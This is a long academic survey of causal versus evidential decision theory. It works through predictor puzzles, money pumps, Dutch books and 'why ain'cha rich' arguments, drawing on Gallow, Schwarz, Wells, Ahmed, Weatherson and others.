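Swapping A for B is worth $40 more than keeping A, whatever *x* is. If he predicted A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If he predicted B, then A holds the bill for $100 and B is empty. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, and swapping costs $60.

But if she swaps, he will have foreseen it, so she will find B empty and be $60 down. The evidential values are

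V(keep) = 0

V(swap) = −60

so an evidential agent keeps her box and breaks even. Because the boxes are symmetrical, the same reasoning applies if she starts with B or C.

In Gallow's published version, the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time and his mistakes are split equally between the other two boxes. The causal values become 70x − 70 for keeping and 70x − 60 for swapping, so the advantage of swapping shrinks to $10. An agent who swaps now has a 10 per cent chance of finding $100 and a 10 per cent chance of finding the bill. These cancel out, so she still loses $60 on average. If the predictor is right with probability *k*, B is worth 150k − 50 dollars more than A to a causal agent, so she will pay something to swap whenever he does better than a random guess among the three boxes.

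### Any starting belief

In Psycho Insurance, a causal agent took the sure loss only if she began by thinking that the predictor had probably foreseen her pressing. Spencer notes a similar condition in Ahmed's Insurance, where she has to start out more than 45 per cent confident that the opaque box holds the debt. Causalists can answer those cases by questioning where the agent's deliberation starts, but they can't answer this one that way, because *x* cancels out when we compare the two acts. If she is sure that she will keep A, she values swapping at $40 and keeping at nothing. If she is sure that she will swap, she values swapping at −$60 and keeping at −$100. So on Skyrms's account of deliberation, she leans further towards swapping wherever she begins, and once she is certain that she will swap, she has no reason to change her mind. Swapping is the only ratifiable act, and permissive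 CDT and best-equilibrium CDT both require it.

Several remedies for the Adversarial Offer fail for the same reason. An agent with imprecise credences who judges each act by its worst case will swap, since swapping is $40 better on every distribution. Risk aversion makes no difference if the predictor is perfect, because swapping is better in both states the agent considers possible. An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² will pay even if the predictor is right only 80 per cent of the time. Neal points out that whole plans in Newcomb Insurance fail Spencer and Wells's condition for letting U guide a choice. Swapping meets that condition, because the agent still knows after choosing to swap that swapping has the higher U.

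Gallow needs only a weak principle, Minimal CDT, on which you must choose one of two options if it would have the higher causal expected utility whichever you chose. The same principle requires two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and the agent's choice about the swap is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. If she keeps her box, she gets $0 or −$100, depending on the prediction, and swapping adds $40 in either case. So a causalist can't easily reject the principle to save the $60 without also losing the case for two-boxing.

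### Having the same box for nothing

Every plan that includes a swap is causally dominated. If the agent takes A and swaps it for B, she ends up $60 poorer than if she had taken B and kept it, whatever is in the box. Likewise, taking and keeping C dominates swapping B for C, and taking and keeping A dominates swapping C for A. The evidential agent keeps her first box and, unlike in the two insurance cases, no other plan dominates hers.

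The causal agent can't avoid the fee, even though she knows from the start that she will get the offer and accept it. If she took B first, she would then pay to swap it for C.

Gallow also describes a version in which a causal agent pays $60 before she takes any box, just to change the order in which she is offered them. If she keeps her money, she may take A or go on to choose between B and C. If she pays, she may take B or go on to choose between A and C. When choosing between only two boxes, she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She knows that if she kept her money and turned down A, she would take C, so she would take A instead. If she paid and turned down B, she would take A, so she would take B instead. She is therefore choosing between A for nothing and B for $60, and she pays. She could have had B for nothing by keeping her money, turning down A and then taking B.

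These preferences run in a circle, which gives the case its name. They also seem to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an irrelevant option can't make a forbidden choice permissible. Gallow illustrates such a violation with an old joke about a man who prefers steak to chicken but orders the chicken when the waiter mentions that there is also fish. A causal agent may not take A when only A and B are on offer. But if all three boxes are on offer and she has no reason to expect one prediction more than another, she values each box at nothing, and A seems as good a choice as any.

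Gallow answers that C is relevant. The causal decision theorist prefers A to C and C to B, so C gives her a new reason to favour A over B. This may clear her of inconsistency, but he admits that she still loses $60.

### Picking among identical boxes

The argument assumes that the predictor can foresee which box she takes first, although she has no reason to prefer any of them. Gallow and Schwarz discussed this in September 2021, in the comments on one of Schwarz's blog posts. Gallow asked which plan a causal agent could adopt at the start. She can't plan to swap, because every plan that includes a swap is dominated. But if she plans to keep her box, CDT will require her to abandon that plan as soon as she has taken one.

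Schwarz replied that she can't rationally choose any of the six plans. If she were certain that she would take A and keep it, for instance, she would think that B held $100 and want B instead. She should therefore remain evenly undecided between the three plans without a swap. Whatever breaks the tie will determine which box she takes, so she will perform an act that she hasn't, in Schwarz's sense, chosen.

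If the predictor can't foresee which box that will be, taking A tells her nothing about his prediction. Swapping is then worth

(40 − 60 − 160)/3 = −60

and keeping is worth 0, so she keeps her box and does as well as the evidential agent. If he can foresee it, Schwarz agreed that she has to swap, and he found the case worrying.

Gallow argued that some acts must be permissible to perform even if nobody can rationally choose them. In that sense, taking A and keeping it is permissible at the start but not after she has taken A. Schwarz accepted that this appears to be so. He suggested that when she finds out which box she has taken, she learns something she couldn't have foreseen, though he agreed it was odd that this made such a difference. It is especially odd because she would want to swap whichever box she had.

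He later argued that she should favour swapping even if she decides before taking a box, though the $60 may then seem wasted because the three predictions are equally likely. The predictor has foreseen both which box she will take and whether she will swap it. If he foresaw a swap, her box holds the bill and the next one is empty. If he foresaw no swap, her box is empty and the next one holds $100. She can't change what the predictor foresaw, and swapping leaves her $40 better off either way.

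### A tragedy of the commons

Gallow's main defence compares the agent to a group of people in a tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, herders share a pasture. Each keeps all the profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage it does, so they all add animals and ruin the grazing, although none of them has acted irrationally. According to Gallow, the stages of a person's life are like separate people who can't coordinate. If the agent can't bind her later self to a course of action, a series of rational choices may lead her to a loss she could foresee.

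Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend a similar view with a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time. She likes apple, but she will have to leave Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. One piece more or less can't make the difference between a finite and an infinite number. So if her choice about one piece doesn't influence her other choices, she is better off taking it. She takes them all and loses Eden. On this view, this happens because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

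Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this excuse because it shows only that Eve would have been fine in a different situation, one where she could bind herself. He allows that her inability to bind herself would excuse a decision theory if no theory could avoid the disaster without binding. But some theories can, including one of his own that resembles policy-CDT. His objection is even stronger in Gallow's case, since an ordinary evidential agent keeps her box without binding herself.

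Schwarz objects to comparing Gallow's agent to the herders. The herders ruin the pasture because each cares about his own animals. Utilitarians who cared only about the total good would not ruin it, he says, and both stages of Gallow's agent care only about her total payoff.

We can prove him right for a finite group whose members agree about how good each combination of acts would be. Suppose each person has an act that serves the common goal better than the alternatives, whatever the others do. If we start from any combination and switch people one at a time, each to their own such act, every switch improves the result, so the combination in which everyone has switched is the best.

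The proof doesn't extend to infinitely many people. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Eve has a separate adviser for each piece of apple, and that the advisers care only about her. No adviser can influence the others, so each rationally recommends taking the piece, and together they get her expelled. Gallow's agent makes only two choices, so this exception doesn't help him.

People with a common goal can also get into trouble if their beliefs differ, as the two selves in Ahmed's Insurance did. Gallow's agent also changes her beliefs, because she learns which box she has taken. If she begins by thinking the three predictions equally likely, the plan of taking A and keeping it is worth $0 to her, and the plan of taking A and swapping it is worth −$60. But once she has taken A, she prefers to swap.

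Even so, the case is not much like a tragedy of the commons. Each herder adds to the damage, but the agent's earlier self does no harm by taking one box rather than another, because her later self will pay to swap whichever one she takes. And if Schwarz is right that she should already favour swapping before she takes a box, the two selves don't disagree about the swap.

### Boxes filled for someone who will swap

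Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, where causalists say one-boxers simply find better boxes. Gallow had already rejected that reply, arguing that someone indifferent between A and B would never pay to swap and would end up with more money in the same environment.

Schwarz denies that the environment is the same. If we watched many rounds of the game with the boxes open, we would see the two kinds of agent face different options. When the predictor expects an evidential agent to take A and keep it, he leaves A empty and puts $100 in B. She can then have $0 by keeping A or $40 by swapping, and she keeps A. When he expects a causal agent to take A and swap it, he puts the bill in A and leaves B empty. She can then lose $100 by keeping A or $60 by swapping, and she swaps. The causal agent chooses the better of her two options, but both are worse than either of the evidential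 agent's. According to Schwarz, this isn't her fault, since she did nothing to put the bill in the box she took.

This explains why causal agents end up poorer, but the parallel with Newcomb's problem is incomplete. Schwarz acknowledges that the causal agent's options are no worse at the first stage. Both agents start with an empty box, a box with $100 and a box with a bill, and only the arrangement differs. Unlike a two-boxer, the causal agent who pays $60 for B could have done better with the same contents by taking B for free a moment earlier.

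A causalist can defend her with Weirich's reply to Newcomb Insurance and say that she never had the option of taking B and keeping it, because she would have gone on to swap it for C. That reply was easier to accept in Newcomb Insurance, where an evidential agent would have made the same second choice. Here only the causal agent accepts the swap, so an evidentialist can say that the swap was the mistake.

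## Whether the set-ups are unfair, and cases where evidential agents pay

Schwarz defends the agent who pays $60 by saying that she faced worse boxes. This is a version of the standard causalist answer to one-boxers' older complaint that two-boxers end up poor in Newcomb's problem ("If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"). Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that the predictor gives one-boxers better options, and Lewis and Joyce later defended the same answer. If this answers the older complaint, it might also defend causal agents in some of the newer cases.

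### Rich because of the options

Wells sets out the complaint in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. An evidentialist can't just say that the act with the higher average is rational, because that average is the act's evidential expected value, V, and causalists deny that V should guide choice. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem than people who follow CDT, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives better advice.

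He rejects this explanation by comparing Newcomb's problem with his Bluecomb case, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Suppose a blue-eyed agent always takes only the opaque box and a green-eyed agent always takes both. The blue-eyed agent gets rich, but she leaves $1,000 behind every time, and nobody would credit her wealth to good judgment. Even under EDT she should take both boxes, because she already knows her eye colour. Now suppose Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have. Wells says one-boxers are rich because they have this feature, just as the blue-eyed agent is rich because of her eyes.

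The parallel isn't exact, because an agent who one-boxes learns that she probably has the brain feature, but learns nothing new about her eyes. The two sides disagree about whether that matters. In a later paper, Ahmed tests the appeal to better opportunities with Frankfurt cases from the debate about free will, in which a hidden controller would step in if someone showed any sign of acting differently, but never needs to. Ahmed argues that anyone who defends two-boxing by appealing to opportunities must also say that people in Frankfurt cases have opportunities that some philosophers will want to deny they have.

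### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing people's winnings is informative only if they faced the same choice. In the blog post *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Schwarz imagines a dinner where supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The supporters of CDT eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT.

Philosophers disagree about when two people face the same choice. Ahmed requires that they have the same information when they choose. By that standard the comparison in Newcomb's problem is fair, and one-boxers do better. Schwarz requires that every relevant fact outside their control be the same, including what is in the opaque box, and then two-boxers always do better by $1,000. Supporters of functional decision theory count more situations as the same choice. They recommend one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent,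 and people who follow this advice generally find the million, while causal and evidential agents generally find an empty box. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own standard without begging the question, and he thinks the same is true of everyone else.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also concludes from the transparent boxes that the wealth of evidential agents doesn't vindicate their theory. He compares decision theory to experimental science, in which a researcher changes one thing and observes the effect. If we change the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns an extra $1,000. If we change the agent's theory, the prediction changes with it, and agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn more. Greene favours the second test, which puts both CDT and EDT at a disadvantage.

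In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) looks for a standard that suits causalists through a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe first proposes comparing her winnings with what other people would have won from the boxes she can expect to find. This works for Newcomb's problem but not for a game with two doors, in which the predictor puts $100 behind the door he expects her not to open. If he is right 80 per cent of the time and she always opens the black door, she averages $20. Someone who always opened the white door would average $80 with the same arrangement of money, but only if the predictor was usually wrong about him. Chloe would then be comparing a predictable person with an unpredictable one, which isn't fair either.

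Chloe ends up judging a choice by how much wealth it creates compared with the alternative, rather than by how much the chooser takes home. Suppose one envelope always holds $20, and another holds $100 if the predictor expected the chooser to leave it and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. People who take the risky envelope average $10, which is $10 less than the safe one would have given them. People who take the safe envelope get $20, which is $70 less than the risky one would have given them on average. Chloe recommends the risky envelope because its shortfall is smaller, although people who follow her advice end up on average with half as much money as people who take the safe one.

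This standard explains how a one-boxer can be both rich and wasteful, but it also excuses some bad purchases. In the Adversarial Offer, someone who buys a box ends up 25 cents worse off on average than if he had kept his dollar. If the seller's mistakes favour neither box, someone who keeps his dollar passes up an average profit of $1.625 on each box. So by Chloe's standard, buying a particular box is better than buying nothing, although people who buy one lose money on average.

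### Losses the agent could have declined

Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish between problems that pay people for following a rival theory and problems in which the agent takes a loss he could have declined.

The seller in the Adversarial Offer does give better options to people she expects to buy nothing, since she fills both boxes for them and only one for everyone else. A causalist could complain that this is unfair. But those people don't benefit from the full boxes, because they don't buy them. They leave with what they brought, and the buyer could have done the same whatever the seller had predicted. The seller's favouritism therefore can't explain why the buyer ends up poorer than someone who walked away, whereas the predictor's generosity in Newcomb's problem does explain how one-boxers get their million.

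The causalist can add that the buyer had a better option than walking away, since the other box usually held $3. That may help justify his attempt to find the full box, but it doesn't show that the set-up was unfair.

The distinction gives less support to some of the other cases. In Dicing with Death, for example, no option guarantees that the agent survives, so she can't walk away.

### Betting on the past

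A predictor who rewards people in advance can look like a cheat, and this may affect how we judge all these cases. Ahmed's Betting on the Past doesn't involve a predictor. In it, Alice is highly confident that her choice is both free and determined by the past. She has to take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
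|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Take Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Alice can't affect the past, so a causal agent in her position uses her present credence in P. If this is *c*, then

U(Bet 1) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

U(Bet 2) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

and Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever *c* is. But if the past determines what she does, P is true exactly when she takes Bet 2. So if she is certain of determinism,

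V(Bet 1) = −1

V(Bet 2) = 1

and CDT tells her to take the bet she is sure to lose instead of the one she is sure to win. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

Weirich replies on behalf of causalists that if Alice takes Bet 1, she learns that P is false, in which case Bet 2 would have cost her $10. He compares her situation to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never makes mistakes, where causalists still recommend taking both boxes.

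It is harder to call this set-up unfair, because nobody arranged the past to reward people who take Bet 2. A causalist can say that those people were lucky, since they could have won $10 by taking Bet 1. But before she chooses, Alice knows which bet goes with the lucky past.

Still, Alice has to take one of the bets, and the result changes if she can refuse both. Bet 2 is never the best option by causal standards, so a causal agent who understands her own reasoning will become confident that she won't take it, and therefore that P is false. Once *c* falls below 1/11, Bet 1 has negative expected value and she refuses both bets. The case therefore shows a causal agent choosing the worse of two bets, but not accepting a loss she could have declined.

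### Two replies about determinism

Kment thinks that Ahmed is right about Alice and that causalists have misunderstood what it means to hold fixed the facts a choice can't affect. A causal agent who values Bet 1 at 11*c* − 1 gives some weight to winning $10. But to win it, she would have to take Bet 1 when the past and the laws of nature guarantee that she takes Bet 2. This can't happen, and Kment regards it as wishful thinking to consider it. If we hold fixed both the laws and the past, she can only lose a dollar on Bet 1 and can only win a dollar on Bet 2.

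On Kment's theory, you should evaluate your options as EDT does on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine your choice, and as CDT does on the assumption that they don't. You then average the two evaluations, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. This gives Alice the right bet, but many causalists will not accept that someone who is certain that the past determines all her choices should always follow EDT, and so take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with orthodox CDT about some versions of that problem, and he restricts the principle of causal dominance accordingly.

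A causalist might try a smaller change and say that if Alice had chosen differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. On that view P depends on her choice, and CDT recommends Bet 2. But Kment describes a second pair of bets, with the same payoffs, on whether the laws and the past as it actually was together guarantee that she chooses the second option. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, this proposition doesn't depend on her choice, and CDT again recommends the losing bet.

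Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against a related challenge from Adam Elga. Elga's agent is very confident in a deterministic theory of nature. In one problem, she bets on the theory by raising her hand or against it by keeping her hand down. In another, keeping her hand down earns her an extra $1,000, but she gets $1 million if the past and the theory together imply that she will raise it. Causalists want her to bet on the theory in the first problem and take the extra $1,000 in the second. Elga proved that, on certain assumptions, no single set of credences makes both choices right according to CDT.

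Fusco replies that the agent doesn't have to use the same credences in both problems. As the agent becomes inclined towards an act, she becomes more confident that the laws predict it. The different prizes incline her towards different acts, so she may start both problems with the same credences and finish with different ones. Unlike Skyrms, Fusco doesn't require each step of deliberation to look like an improvement. The agent may settle on any ratifiable act, including one that looked worse when she began.

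This shows that the causal agent isn't inconsistent, but Alice still loses a dollar. She takes Bet 1 because it is worth $9 more than Bet 2 however her credences change. All she gains from Fusco's approach is the assurance that she would have lost $10 on Bet 2.

Fusco also describes a reply by Joyce, who thinks that if determinism is true, Alice isn't really making a decision, because one of her options is impossible. He concludes that we should judge her options by what would happen if determinism were false. But then the past doesn't guarantee that she takes Bet 2, so P is false, and she loses $1 on Bet 1 or $10 on Bet 2. This supports Bet 1 by setting aside every case in which either bet could win.

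### An ordinary bookmaker

A contributor to an online forum has proposed a scheme in which a human bookmaker makes money from several nearly identical causal agents because they can't coordinate. It needs neither a predictor nor determinism. Suppose, for example, that the bookmaker offers each of two copies of a computer program a red or a blue ticket for $1. A ticket pays $3 unless the other copy buys one of the same colour. The copies choose at the same time and can't communicate, and each thinks the other will probably make the same choice.

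At least one colour's ticket has at least an even chance of paying, so a causal copy values it at $1.50 or more and buys it. If the copies choose the same colour three times in four, each loses an average of 25 cents. Evidential copies would not buy a ticket. This is the Adversarial Offer with the other copy in place of the predictor. The bookmaker doesn't have to know which colour the copies will choose, and he offers everyone the same tickets on the same terms.

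The copies could protect themselves by flipping separate coins, as the buyer could by flipping one, but identical programs may have no source of randomness that differs between them.

### A fair coin and a light

According to Wells, Lewis looked for a case that would let two-boxers ask evidentialists why they were poor, and concluded that there wasn't one. Arntzenius later proposed a series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. Before each game, an agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox, and a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. An evidential agent always prefers the Red Sox, because she will win $2 instead of $1 if told she will win, and lose $1 instead of $2 if told she will lose. She loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains an average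 of 70 cents.

Wells doesn't think this case succeeds. People who bet on the Red Sox do better, both among those who hear that they will win and among those who hear that they will lose. A causal agent also doesn't always bet on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, then whichever team she is about to bet on, she concludes that it will lose and prefers the other, so she has the same trouble deciding as the man in Damascus.

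Wells's own case, Newcomb Coin Toss, avoids these problems. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000, and paying gets her nothing extra. After the toss, a predictor foresees whether she will pay and switches a light on or off according to these rules.

| | He expects her to pay for the box | He expects her to take it for free |
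|---|---|---|
| The box holds the cheque | On or off, with equal chances | On |
| The box holds the invoice | Off | On or off, with equal chances |

The agent can look at the light before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without seeing it.

Suppose that the predictor never makes mistakes and that an evidential agent sees the light on. If she pays for the box, he expected her to, and the light would have been off if the box held the invoice. So it must hold the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two-thirds. Her values are therefore

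V(pay for the box) = 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000

V(take it for free) = ⅔ × 6,000 − ⅓ × 4,000 ≈ 2,667

and she pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free would tell her that it certainly holds the invoice, while paying would leave a one in three chance of a cheque:

V(pay for the box) = ⅓ × 3,000 − ⅔ × 7,000 ≈ −3,667

V(take it for free) = −4,000

So she pays $3,000 whatever the light shows.

Before the evidential agent looks, her choice about the box gives her no evidence about what is in it. Taking it for free is worth $1,000 to her, and paying $3,000 for it is worth −$2,000. She knows that she will pay for the box if she sees the light, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing it, and then takes the box for free. On average she loses $1,000. A causal agent never pays for a box she can have for free, so she has no reason to avoid the light and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that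 the two agents make the same choices if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

The coin settled what was in the boxes before the predictor arrived, so the causal agent didn't get better ones. The evidential agent would have been $2,000 richer if she had taken the same box without paying the fee. She follows a causally dominated plan, as the causal agent does in Newcomb Insurance.

An evidentialist could say that she pays only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free after seeing the light. Wells answers that the causal agent can't commit in advance either and still does better, so this inability can't explain why their results differ.

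Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which evidential agents end up poorer. Ahmed argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each of the four problems that the story could describe. Part of his objection is that the two agents have different evidence when they decide about the fee, because one expects to pay for the box if she sees the light and the other expects to take it for free. Causal agents who expected to follow EDT at the second stage would pay the fee too.

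That is true, but it only moves the criticism to the second stage, as it did for the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday. The fee makes sense because EDT would later require the agent to pay $3,000 for nothing. The evidentialist does at least learn something between the two choices, whereas the buyer learns nothing overnight. But she would pay for the box whether the light was on or off, and she knows this before she looks.

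### A demon who guesses the coin

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that evidentialists can use Ahmed's objection. One-boxers and two-boxers also have different opinions about what is in front of them, since one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument in Newcomb's problem either.

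Weatherson then gives a case in which the agents agree about everything relevant when they reach the choice they differ on. The agent sees how a fair coin lands and announces "up" or "down". A demon, who can't see the coin, hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. Before the game, he predicted with near-perfect accuracy what she would announce for each way the coin could land. He wants to guess correctly, and guesses by tossing his own coin if her announcement is uninformative or surprises him. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

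| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she announces "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she announces "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she announces "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she announces "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should announce "up" after heads, and the demon knows this. If the coin lands tails, the agent's prospects depend on what the demon predicted she would do in that case.

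| After tails | "Up" predicted | "Down" predicted |
|---|---|---|
| She announces "up" | 34 | 40 |
| She announces "down" | 22 | 44 |

If he predicted "up", either announcement makes him toss his coin, so each figure in that column is an average. If he predicted "down", he takes "up" to mean heads and "down" to mean tails.

An evidential agent expects 34 from "up" and 44 from "down", so she announces "down". Her announcements therefore always reveal how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

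Both announcements are ratifiable, so different versions of CDT disagree. Gallow's version favours "up", which is better by 12 when the demon predicts it, while "down" is better by only 4 when he predicts that. Someone who follows Gallow always announces "up", so the demon has to guess at random. She averages

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127

which is about three times as much. Best-equilibrium CDT recommends "down" and does no better than EDT, and permissive CDT allows either. So the case shows that one form of CDT can outperform EDT, but it doesn't show that causal reasoning is better in general.

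Weatherson replaces the payoff of 400 with an unknown amount, *x*, which makes the average for Gallow's agent (108 + *x*)/4. The evidential agent does better if *x* is below 60. But *x* is a prize for heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently defend their theory by pointing to how much money its followers make. He isn't trying to refute EDT itself.

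An evidentialist can reply that once the coin has landed tails, the agent can no longer get the 400, and "down" is the best announcement. She would have liked to commit to "up" before the toss, just as a two-boxer would have liked to commit to one-boxing before the prediction. The reply seems right, but it resembles the one causalists give when evidentialists ask them why they aren't rich. Weatherson's agent also gains at least 40 in every case, so nobody has exploited her.

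### Paying for better news

In other cases, an evidential agent does pay for nothing. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe John, whose kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before they do either, he sees a light in each of two rounds. It is green with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads, and red with probability 0.9 if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

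John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured should be 0.9. If he is someone who pays, he may be looking at a light that he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails. To settle a dispute about how to reason with erased memories, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes one round's light bright and the other's dim. John's credence in torture is then about 0.867 if he pays, so an evidential agent in his position will pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture.

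The payment has no effect on the coin. People who pay see more red lights, but they are tortured just as often as people who don't pay. John could have kept his dollar without making anything worse, so this case is much closer to the Adversarial Offer than Weatherson's game is. Isaacs and Levinstein also prefer their case to Wells's, because they agree with Ahmed that Wells's agents don't face the same problem. According to both CDT and functional decision theory, John should not pay.

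An evidentialist could object that the case depends on memory loss, which some consider a failure of rationality. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that John could instead have a twin who makes the same choices. They allow that requiring acts to be ratifiable would plausibly change what EDT recommends, but that requirement has its own problems. An evidentialist can also accept that John pays and say that learning he has paid gives him a reason to be less afraid. But John can reason this way only because he doesn't know which round he is in, and paying doesn't change what will happen to him.

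*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case in which an evidential agent pays a blackmailer. An automated trading agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can read its source code finds out whether there is a scandal. He demands money only if there is no scandal and he foresees that the agent will pay, or if there is one and he foresees that it will refuse. When the demand arrives, refusing is evidence of a scandal and paying is evidence that there isn't one, so an evidential agent pays any sum below $150 million. Scandals are just as common for agents that pay as for agents that refuse, but an agent that pays gets a demand in the 99.6 per cent of cases when there is no scandal.

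### Sleeping Beauty

Dutch books against evidential agents come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory of Monday in between. Philosophers called "halfers" say her credence in heads when she wakes should be one half, and "thirders" say it should be one third.

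*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) discusses a Dutch book against halfers that Christopher Hitchcock devised. In a simplified version, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that wins $15 if the coin lands tails and loses $15 if it lands heads. Each time she wakes, the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Both bets seem fair to a halfer. But if she accepts every offer, she loses $5 however the coin lands, because after tails she makes the second bet twice.

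Rachael Briggs pointed out that this works only if the halfer follows CDT. A causal agent thinks about today's bet alone and values it at zero. An evidential agent expects to make the same choice whenever she wakes, so she counts the loss twice if the coin landed tails:

½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5

She refuses, and the bookmaker can't complete the Dutch book. So it seemed that halfers could protect themselves by adopting EDT.

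*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) argues that EDT doesn't offer general protection against Dutch books. It constructs one for a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem that works against evidential agents whether they are halfers or thirders. The construction requires that Beauty's choice be evidence about what she would do at other moments when her information is different but symmetrical, not only when it is identical.

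An evidentialist could escape by denying that Beauty's choice in one situation is evidence about what she would do in its mirror image. But it would be odd for her to learn a lot about herself from that choice and nothing about how she would act in the mirror-image case. The link is especially hard to deny for someone who accepts that near-identical agents provide evidence about each other.

### Whether the charges cancel out

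Losses by evidential agents affect who can use the purchase of an overpriced box as an argument against CDT, though they don't make the purchase any wiser. An evidentialist who says that a theory must be false if it leads people to pay for nothing has to explain why John's dollar doesn't refute EDT. Someone who rejects both theories, as functional decision theorists do, can raise the objection against both.

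Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, warns against trusting our reactions to such losses. In his short play, set at a university full of predictors, Professor Causey keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets. If an outlet predicted that he would touch it, touching it gives him a shock and leaving it alone gives him a slightly worse one. If it predicted that he wouldn't, touching it plays a pleasant melody and leaving it alone does nothing. Touching is better whatever the outlet predicted, so he does it, and he keeps getting shocked while everyone else walks past unharmed.

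Professor Evidentia wants to give a visitor an electric shock for the visitor's own good. Last week, a machine predicted whether she would do so today. It gave the visitor 20 shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't, and none if it predicted that she would. Evidentia reasons that the visitor will have had one shock in total if she goes ahead and 20 if she doesn't. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, she puts her fingers in her ears.

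Both professors seem absurd, but their choices have the same structure, so a theory on which one chooses wrongly should imply that the other chooses rightly. Elga suspects that our intuitions respond to irrelevant details of the stories. For example, we may find it hard to believe that Causey's outlets aren't ordinary. He thinks defenders of either theory also need to explain why the opposing intuition is tempting.

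The losses still require different conditions. The Adversarial Offer requires only one choice by an agent who remembers everything, and he thinks the box overpriced as soon as he has bought it. Wells's case requires two choices with new information in between, and the cases of Isaacs and Levinstein and of Conitzer rely on memory loss or on agents who mirror each other. The blackmail case requires only one choice, but the researcher knows about the scandal and the agent doesn't, so it isn't a Dutch book in the strict sense. An evidentialist can reasonably say that her theory is harder to exploit. A causalist can answer that the only reason the evidentialist doesn't regret paying the blackmailer is that she judges the payment by the same standard that led her to make it.
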